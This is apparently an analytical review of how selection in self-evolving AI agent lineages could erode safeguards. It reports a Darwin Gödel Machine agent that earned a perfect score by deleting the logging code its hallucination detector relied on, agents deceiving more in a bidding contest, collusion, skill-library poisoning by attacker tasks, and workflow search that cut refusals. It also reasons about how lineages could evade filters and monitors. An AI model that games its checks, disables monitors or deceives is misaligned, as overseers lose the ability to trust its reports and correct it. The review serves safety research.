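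Each test consisted of 21 tasks. An attacker wrote nine of them, nine were related but harmless, and the last three were harmless tasks in a new session where only the skill library carried over. The researchers ran 25 tests on each of 21 combinations of agent and skill-learning method, all using the same underlying model. Every combination saved unsafe skills, and 15 of the 21 caused harm in the new session. Without skill learning, harm in the new session was close to zero.

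The attacker's tasks caused nearly all of this harm. When harmless tasks replaced them, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. Zhao and colleagues found that harmless experience reduces safety, but they tested agents on harmful requests, while Xutao Mao and colleagues tested the new session on innocent ones. Both findings can hold, because an agent can become more willing to obey a harmful request without starting to cause harm unprompted.

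Learning from experience improved performance on the harmless tasks in 15 of the 21 combinations and raised compliance with the attacker's tasks in 17. An operator who compared methods only by how much useful work the agents did could easily pick one that also made the agents less safe.

### Selecting a workflow for its coding score

The workflow experiment is the clearest case of selection among variants in Shao and colleagues' paper. AFlow is a program that generates alternative workflows, tests each one and builds on those that score well. It ran for 20 iterations on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, starting from a single call to Qwen2.5-72B. Shao and colleagues then took the workflow with the best coding score and tested it on the harmful requests in RedCode-Gen. The refusal rate had fallen from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded had risen from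 54.4% to 83.1%.

HumanEval contains ordinary programming problems, so there was no evident reason for the search to favour workflows that refused less. The winning workflow asks the model for three separate solutions, then has it choose among them or combine them. This is sensible for writing code, but on a harmful request it gives the model three chances to comply, and the final step tends to select a detailed answer. Shao and colleagues describe this step choosing a program with working malicious communications over one that only printed a simulation.

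Repeated tries alone could produce a fall of this size. If the model refused 36.3% of the time on each of three independent tries, it would refuse all three on only 4.8% of requests (0.363³), close to the observed 5.6%. The match may be partly a coincidence, because the researchers used a setting with little randomness, so the three answers would often agree. But it suggests that selection for coding ability could favour a design that works like a small Best-of-N attack, without making the model more willing to help with harmful requests.

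The experiment doesn't show that selection was necessary. Shao and colleagues report refusal rates for the starting workflow and the winner, but not for the workflows the search rejected. If the rejected workflows also refused much less than the starting one, almost any added complexity might have had the same effect. Instructing the final step to consider safety raised the refusal rate only to 13.1%.

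Of these experiments, AFlow also comes closest to a direct test of prompt optimisation, in which a program rewrites an agent's instructions to raise its task score and someone measures refusals before and after. Such a test would show whether selection removes safety instructions that slow the agent or lower its score. AFlow's result can't show this, because the change that seems to have mattered added a step rather than removing a rule.

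### The alignment tipping process

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, argue that experience can bring an agent to a tipping point, after which rewarded behaviour overrides its training. They tested this on three trained habits: using a tool when a problem needs it, not colluding, and keeping to an assigned role. None of the experiments measured refusals.

In the first experiment, an agent solved mathematics problems either directly, for a deduction of 0.2 points, or with a coding tool, for a deduction of 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on a simple problem and 5 on a hard one. The researchers trained two versions of a small model, Qwen3-4B, to use the tool appropriately. They trained one with DPO, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, and the other with GRPO, which reinforces the higher-scoring answers in a group. They then showed each version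 a history of up to five rounds on simple problems and tested it on hard ones.

| Model | Tool use on hard problems: no history → five rounds | Accuracy on hard problems: no history → five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% → 24.8% | 54.8% → 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% → 28.7% | 62.4% → 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% → 17.2% | 59.2% → 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% → 47.1% | 32.5% → 25.5% |

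The extra 0.5-point penalty for using the tool is worth accepting on a simple problem only if the tool raises the chance of a correct answer by about 42 percentage points. On a hard problem, 10 percentage points are enough. The models were therefore right to stop using the tool on simple problems, but they mistakenly carried the habit over to hard ones. I would call this learning from unrepresentative experience. It is still worrying for a safety check that matters only in rare cases, because in most of an agent's experience the check will have a drawback and no benefit.

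The second experiment is closer to selection. Eight agents repeatedly chose whether to collude, and each could see the others' past choices and payoffs. The colluders' capital grew by 20% if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20% if too few did. Strategies could spread by imitation, though no agent was copied.

Training against collusion initially reduced it. When success required four colluders, 76.8% of untrained agents colluded, compared with 57.1% after DPO and 35.7% after GRPO. Over three rounds, collusion then rose if success required two or four colluders. If it required six or eight, early attempts failed and collusion fell, often almost to zero. Whether imitation weakened or restored the trained behaviour therefore depended on whether collusion succeeded. The experiment ran for only three rounds, and the published rates are consistent with eight agents in each of seven environments,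 or just 56 decisions per round.

In the third experiment, two groups of agents bargained over a number for six rounds, with one group assigned to raise it and the other to lower it. The untrained Qwen3-4B and GPT-4.1-mini increasingly acted against their assigned roles, while violations by the version trained with DPO stayed low. The first two experiments support Han and colleagues' broader conclusion that training offers limited protection, but this one is a counterexample.

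### Deception in a bidding contest

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *Evolving Deception* that competition makes deception "an evolutionarily stable strategy". In each of 50 scenarios, two agents bid for a contract, and a third, GPT-4o, chose the winner without knowing what either could really do. The losing or winning agent could then reflect on the session and rewrite its own instructions. GPT-4o, given access to the facts, also counted false claims.

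When the instructions didn't mention deception, the six models told at least one falsehood in 84% to 94% of sessions. After one revision, they did so in 90% to 98%. The share of conversational turns containing a deceptive claim rose more, by 12 to 20 percentage points in every model. GPT-5's share rose from 64% to 78%, and its win rate from 6% to 48%. Deception therefore increased, but it hardly "emerged", since nearly every session contained some before the revision.

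The experiment doesn't test evolutionary stability. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone in a population uses it, a rare alternative can't do better and spread. Testing for this requires a population and many rounds of copying. Ying and colleagues allowed one agent a single revision to isolate the immediate effect.

Some agents also revised their instructions with honesty as the goal. Gemini 2.5 Pro then won every contract and made deceptive claims in only about 40% of its turns. But by the paper's measure, it made more false claims per session than agents that revised freely, so this wasn't a clean test of whether agents can win honestly. Strategies that agents developed for deception transferred better to new scenarios. Qwen won all of them with its deceptive strategy and 67% with its honesty-guided one.

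### When safety counts towards the score

Two unrelated systems from 2026, both called SafeEvolve, include safety in what they reward.

Xutao Mao and colleagues built a system to control a skill library. A language model rates each new skill for risk, and a second step can delete or narrow unsafe passages but never add text. The system ranks skills by usefulness minus risk and retires those that lead to harm. They compared it with a version that used the same machinery but based its decisions only on usefulness. They also tested a gentler version, SafeEvolve-UP, which accepts a repair only if the skill still works on harmless tasks.

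| Control on the skill library | Harm in the new session | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Usefulness only | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 5.3% | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve cut harm by about four-fifths but also reduced useful work by nearly 13 percentage points. SafeEvolve-UP kept most of the reduction in harm with almost no loss of useful work. More surprisingly, selecting for usefulness alone removed well over half of the harm while the agents completed more tasks. Selection for performance can evidently protect safety when unsafe skills also perform poorly. Each rate covers 150 tasks, so the gap between 8.0% and 4.0% is only six tasks. None of the controls did much to stop the attacker's original tasks, which still succeeded at least 66% of the time.

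*SafeEvolve* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) selects on safety more directly. The system proposes a change to one part of an agent's safety prompt or skills, tests the old and new versions on the same tasks, and keeps the change only if the combined score for safety and usefulness improves enough. It also rejects changes that worsen safety, ordinary task performance or execution quality. This is true selection, though between only two candidates at a time. The system then trains the model's weights to use the evolved text, again with safety in the reward.

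The experiments used two small models with 4 billion parameters each. AgentHarm measures how agents respond to harmful requests, and AgentDojo is the prompt-injection benchmark that Nasr and colleagues used.

| Measure | Qwen3.5-4B: before → after | Qwen3-4B-Instruct: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (AgentHarm) | 29.0% → 83.8% | 7.4% → 71.9% |
| Score on harmless tasks (AgentHarm) | 83.1 → 71.3 | 43.6 → 63.4 |
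| Successful prompt injections (AgentDojo) | 2.4% → 0.8% | 13.4% → 2.4% |
| Tasks completed without an attack (AgentDojo) | 59.8% → 61.9% | 44.3% → 60.8% |
| Tasks completed under attack (AgentDojo) | 60.0% → 56.8% | 35.9% → 52.1% |

The weaker model improved on every measure in the table, whereas Qwen3.5-4B refused far more harmful requests but lost almost 12 points on AgentHarm's harmless tasks. The paper's claim to strengthen safety "without sacrificing capability" is therefore too strong. Zhao and colleagues had found a similar tradeoff when they stored refusals in memory.

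Much of the improvement in refusals came before any selection. With Qwen3.5-4B's weights unchanged, the full set of evolved skills raised refusals from 29.0% to 77.0%. The general safety skills, which the evolution process had not changed, raised them to 65.7% on their own. Selection among edits can therefore account for at most about 11 points of the 48-point increase, although the full set also roughly halved the score for harmful compliance compared with the general skills alone.

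Rewarding safety also isn't enough by itself. When Qinghua Mao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with the same reward but without the safety prompt and skills, its refusal rate fell slightly, from 29.0% to 25.1%, and the share of AgentDojo tasks it completed when not under attack fell by almost half. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the same training cut the refusal rate from 7.4% to 2.3%.

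## What carries over to agent lineages

The jailbreak searches did not change the target's safeguards, and they rewarded prompts for getting past them. In an agent lineage, new versions often inherit the text that contains the safety rules, which leaves the safeguards more exposed to change than in a jailbreak search. However, the score usually measures ordinary work, so there is weaker selection pressure to remove them.

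### Two systems built around a fixed model

In *Promptbreeder*, Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023) evolved instructions that help a language model solve a given kind of problem, without changing the model's weights. Their program keeps 50 units, each typically containing two task prompts and a third prompt that tells the model how to rewrite them. In each generation, it pairs the units at random, scores them on 100 questions, and overwrites the loser of each pair with an altered copy of the winner. After 20 to 30 generations, the evolved prompts beat hand-designed methods on most tests of arithmetic and common sense.

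One of the best prompts for a set of school maths problems was just the word "SOLUTION" and a stray quotation mark. Selection on a score can evidently discard nearly everything a person would put in a prompt.

These prompts contained no safety rule that could be lost. The paper's main text has no section on safety, and its experiments test reasoning and hate speech classification, not refusals. But we can use its copying procedure to estimate roughly how long a rule would last. One of the nine ways of altering a prompt, all equally likely, ignores the parent and writes a new prompt from the problem description. The program replaces half the population each generation, so this alteration alone would remove a rule from about one prompt in 18 each time. After 25 generations, only about a quarter of the prompts would still have the rule, even if the rule had no effect on the score. An operator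 could prevent this by putting the rule in the problem description.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, evolved whole coding agents, including their prompts, tools and code. The system starts with one agent and adds offspring to an archive. In each of 80 iterations it picks a parent, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes an improvement and edits its own code to produce a new agent. The system tests the new agent on 10 coding tasks, then on 50 more if it can still edit code, and tests the best agents on 200 in all. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% to 50%, again with a fixed model. Selection is fairly weak because the archive keeps every agent that can still edit code, and even a low-scoring agent has some chance of becoming a parent.

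Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits and recorded every change. They found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour, though they don't report testing refusals. They warn that a benchmark that leaves out safety could let misalignment grow over successive generations.

One side experiment produced something close to the loss of a safeguard. With very long inputs, the model sometimes wrote out imaginary tool calls and results instead of using its tools, so the researchers rewarded agents for avoiding this. Their detector relied on markers that the agent's code logged whenever it really used a tool. One agent, after two modifications in its lineage, earned a perfect score without fixing the problem. It had been told not to change the markers, but it deleted the code that logged them, so the detector could no longer find the imaginary tool calls.

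This is a single case, and the agent lost a monitoring device, not a refusal. The model also wrote the decisive change in one edit, so selection didn't build it gradually. But a perfect score would make that agent a favoured parent. The researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agents, and they report that this kind of cheating was more common when the agents could see those functions.

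*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes successors to this system. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while it works.

The table compares these systems with jailbreak search and with a lineage of agents in commercial use. The last column is hypothetical.

| | Jailbreak search | Promptbreeder | Darwin Gödel Machine | Agents in commercial use |
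|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is copied | Attack prompts | Task prompts and the prompts that rewrite them | The agent's code, including its prompts and tools | Instructions, memory, skills or code |
| Who or what selects | The search program | The search program | The search program | Operators and customers, or a program they set up |
| What is rewarded | Getting past a safeguard | Correct answers | Solved coding tasks | Finished work, low cost, few complaints |
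| Tests per generation | From one per prompt to 100 or more | 100 questions per unit, up to 5,000 in all | 10, 60 or 200 tasks for each new agent | However many tasks the agents do between rounds of copying |
| Is the safeguard inherited? | No, it belongs to the target | Only if it is in the evolving text | Yes, if it is in the agent's own code | Written rules usually, refusals and filters usually not |

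In every column, a person or a program that a person set up does the selecting. *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (2021) calls this artificial selection and contrasts it with programs that copy themselves as long as they meet the conditions for survival. The distinction matters a good deal here because a person who selects can also reject, although Godfrey-Smith thought it unimportant for deciding what counts as evolution.

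### Why safeguards might erode

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) gives the best-known argument that competition will favour agents with weaker constraints. He argues that AI agents will meet the usual conditions for natural selection, because companies will adapt them to different uses, base new versions on old ones and copy the most successful designs.

Hendrycks then compares an agent instructed never to break the law with one instructed not to get caught breaking it. The second agent may rarely break the law, but it has every option the first has and more, so it should do better whenever a violation would benefit it and go unnoticed. Companies that use such agents will tend to beat their rivals, and the rivals will copy them. Hendrycks presents this as a fictional scenario and calls it "far from certain". The argument also depends on the agent judging well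 when a violation will help, since an agent that misjudges this could do worse than one that follows the rule.

Experiments support separate parts of this argument. Jailbreak searches show that prompts are easy to vary and that some variants get past trained refusals. Two of the filters that Nasr and colleagues tested roughly halved the ordinary work an agent completed, so safeguards can lower an agent's score. The self-evolving agents in the previous section became less safe while improving at harmless tasks, and the text or workflow responsible carried over into their later steps. None of these experiments shows selection removing a safety rule because the rule slowed an agent down.

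Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this in agent lineages in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, though they studied accuracy rather than safety. They gave 20 agents the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. The agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. When an agent ran out of money, an altered copy of one of the five most profitable agents replaced it. The agents never learned the rules of the market or how well they were doing, so they couldn't plan around them.

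One market fined agents for wrong answers, while another charged them for each token they wrote and did not penalize mistakes. In a control with no market, the program chose at random which agents reproduced and which were removed. The figures are averages over ten runs.

| Condition | Accuracy: first round → last | Tokens per answer: first round → last | Founding lineages left (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
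| Fines for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 |
| Charge per token | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 |
| Random copying | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 |

In the second market, accuracy collapsed even though nobody rewarded wrong answers, because selection for short answers removed the written working that the model needs to get these problems right. Evolved prompts told agents to show no reasoning, and one included the line "Silence is mandatory". Selection might also remove a safety check that takes extra tokens, but this is an inference, since none of the agents had one.

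In eight of the ten runs, every agent at the end descended from a single founder, even though the token market replaced only about two agents per round. That is about 50 in a run, or two and a half times the population. A trait with no effect on profit could therefore spread or vanish just because that founder happened to have it or lack it. If one founder in 20 lacked a safety rule that had no effect on profit, there would be about a 5% chance that its line took over and the rule disappeared.

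The random-copying control is a reason for caution about Promptbreeder-style estimates of loss. Accuracy and length both rose in that condition, though neither rise was statistically significant, which suggests that the rewriting model may tend to elaborate prompts. It might also add safety language that a parent prompt lacked. This would appear in the transmission term of Price's equation and could offset some of the selection against a rule.

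The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels expect what they call evolvable AI to inherit traits acquired during use and to improve by design, without relying on chance mutations, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes their suggestion that a system could also find useful code elsewhere and incorporate it, much as bacteria pick up antibiotic resistance from other lineages. Text that bypasses refusals could then spread between agents that share no recent ancestor, as jailbreak prompts already spread between users.

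### Why they might not

Unlike a jailbreak search, an agent lineage may gain nothing when a safeguard fails. A coding agent may never receive a request that its model would refuse, in which case a version with weaker refusals has no advantage. If that version causes harm, its operator may shut it down.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent planners direct more of it. They compare AI development to the domestication of animals. An essay from Human Progress makes the comparison with dogs, since breeders select against aggression and owners put down dogs that attack people or don't let them breed. In a talk, *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry says he expects companies to select helpful and unaggressive systems in the same way, even in a competitive race. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying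 Yet?*, he counts the evolution of system prompts as domestication too, because people set the benchmarks and control which versions reproduce.

The skill-library experiment by Xutao Mao and colleagues supports this side, since selecting purely for usefulness removed much of the harm.

The comparison with dogs is weakest where harm is hard to notice. An owner almost always notices a bite, but in the Darwin Gödel Machine's side experiment, the agent that had disabled the detector got full marks on the benchmark. The researchers found the cheating only because they also examined what the agent had done.

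*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that breeders of complex AI systems can judge them only by their behaviour, which limits how well breeders can test for rare catastrophic failures. It also describes a tradeoff between how useful a system is and how well people can control it.

The two sides disagree less than this exchange suggests. Boudry and Friederich accept that AIs reproducing without human supervision could be very dangerous. Müller and colleagues distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where nobody does, and want reproduction to stay under human control. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, sometimes by exploiting weaknesses in other machines, but acknowledge that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution". None of these works studies a self-sustaining lineage in the wild.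 The two sides still disagree about how reliably human selection protects safeguards and how soon people might lose control of it.

Rana and Singh (2026) object in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators can't use the distinction between breeder and ecosystem without measurable thresholds. A simple model of selection shows which quantities would need measuring.

### How strong selection has to be

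Suppose that agents without a safeguard leave 1 + s times as many copies as agents with it. If q is the share of agents without it, their odds, q/(1 − q), grow by the same factor in each generation:

odds after t generations = starting odds × (1 + s)^t

Going from 1% to 50% raises the odds from 1/99 to 1, which takes ln 99/ln(1 + s) generations. This assumes a large population, constant s and perfect copying. In a small population, a new variant can die out by luck before it spreads. The last column gives the chance that a single new variant's line survives, assuming the number of copies each agent leaves follows a Poisson distribution.

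| s | Generations from 1% to 50% | Chance that a single variant's line survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 462 | 2% |
| 0.05 | 94 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 11 | 58% |
| 2 | 4 | 94% |

In the first section's hypothetical example, agents without the approval rule left three copies each and agents with it left one, so s was 2. When s is 0, only drift and copying errors can change the share of agents that have the safeguard. When s is negative, selection favors the safeguard.

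Promptbreeder's rules suggest what s might be in a real system. Suppose a safety rule lowers a prompt's true accuracy from 80% to 79%, and each prompt in a pair answers its own random set of 100 questions. Luck mostly decides which prompt wins, and the one without the rule wins about 57% of the time, so s is about 0.14. Starting from one unit in 50, prompts without the rule would need about 30 generations to reach half the population, which is as long as a typical run. If the rule lowered accuracy by five percentage points, they would need about eight generations. These accuracy losses are hypothetical, and nobody has measured how much a safety rule lowers accuracy in Promptbreeder.

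The threat of being shut down also fits into s. Suppose that dropping the safeguard lets an agent do enough extra work to earn 1 + b times as many copies, but the operator catches and retires a share d of such agents before they are copied. Then

1 + s = (1 + b)(1 − d)

Selection favours the safeguard only if d is greater than b/(1 + b). For a 5% advantage, the operator has to catch about one offender in 21 each generation, and for a 50% advantage, one in three. The critics' argument therefore works well for safeguards against frequent, visible harm. But if only one offender in 1,000 does anything noticeable in a generation, retiring it barely changes s.

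Testing an agent before copying it can also miss rare failures. If an agent fails dangerously on one task in 1,000, a test of 60 tasks has about a 6% chance of revealing the problem, and a test of 200 tasks has about an 18% chance. Even these figures assume that the tests include the kind of task on which the agent fails.

After one bad incident, operators can restore the rule in every agent at once, which no dog breeder can do. The model leaves out this option. It is a strong objection to the arithmetic above, provided the first incident is survivable and somebody traces it to the missing rule.

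Even when selection favours a safeguard, some agents may lack it. If a share u of copies loses the safeguard by accident and s is negative, the share of agents without it settles at about u/|s|. With one faulty copy in 100, one agent in five would lack the safeguard at s = −0.05, and one in 50 at s = −0.5. If copies lose the safeguard faster than selection removes the faulty ones, the safeguard eventually disappears.

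Hendrycks expects generations to pass quickly, with up to thousands of modifications an hour. Agents can be copied that fast, but selection also requires testing them, which takes longer. A Darwin Gödel Machine run on SWE-bench took about two weeks to produce 80 agents. Skipping most of the testing would speed up reproduction but make the scores noisier, which reduces s.

### Which safeguards a lineage can reach

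Written safeguards are the most exposed, because a lineage can delete them. Any process that rewrites an agent's instructions can drop a rule by accident, and selection will favour the loss if following the rule uses more time or tokens, or means fewer tasks get completed. An operator can avoid both problems by keeping the rule outside the inherited text and adding it again every time an agent runs. Zhang and colleagues expect it to be hard to give a self-improving system an incentive to keep its safety directives, and similarly suggest an unmodifiable part that could evaluate and halt the rest. Their agents already couldn't modify the archive or parent-selection code.

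However, protecting a rule's wording doesn't guarantee that agents will obey it, because the text they inherit can still contradict the rule or bury it among instructions to finish the job.

A lineage that can't change its model's weights can still get around a trained refusal, even though it can't delete it. Needless refusals are the most likely source of pressure to do so. Gupta and Tanwisuth's results suggest that evolved text would mostly make a model less likely to refuse both safe and unsafe requests. With the figures from the first section's example, text that cuts needless refusals from 25% to 10% would also raise the share of unsafe requests that get through from 3% to 10%.

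If one in ten of the lineage's tasks were harmless but looked risky enough to provoke such refusals, the new text would raise its overall score by up to 1.5 percentage points, more than the one-point difference in the Promptbreeder example. This is an inference from experiments on single prompts, but it suggests how selection on harmless work could weaken refusals of harmful requests. This pressure would be absent in a lineage that never receives borderline requests, and an operator could counter it by including unsafe requests in the tests and deducting points for compliance.

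Inherited code can also remain useful after the underlying model is replaced. When Zhang and colleagues moved their best agent from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19% for the starting agent on the same model. Useful tools and workflows evidently transfer, and a workflow that bypasses refusals might too, although jailbreak prompts have had mixed success on new models. If the inherited code specifies which model to call, a new version of the agent could also switch to a model that refuses less.

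A lineage can't disable or go around an external filter that runs on machines the agents can't alter and reads everything that passes in or out. By contrast, the detector with the deleted markers depended on code inside the agent, so an edit to the agent was enough to disable it.

Selection can still favour agents whose outputs happen to pass the filter. Every blocked action is a lost task, so a lineage gets some of the feedback that a jailbreak search uses. The best filters make success by luck unlikely. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts against the latest version of Anthropic's filter. At that rate, about one in 40 runs the size of the Darwin Gödel Machine's, with roughly 5,000 tests each, would find such a weakness, and the testers were deliberately looking for one. A weak filter that often blocks legitimate work would be much easier to evade, and a lineage would gain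 far more by evading it.

These limits depend on who controls the machines. An agent with full control of its own host could switch off a filter running there, and one with access to its weights could train its refusals away or replace the model. Zhang and colleagues envision agents that rewrite their own training scripts, but left this for future work, partly because of the computation required. A lineage that runs on a closed model through a provider's interface cannot reach the weights or the provider's filters, however many generations pass, unless it breaks into the provider's systems or moves to a model it can run itself.
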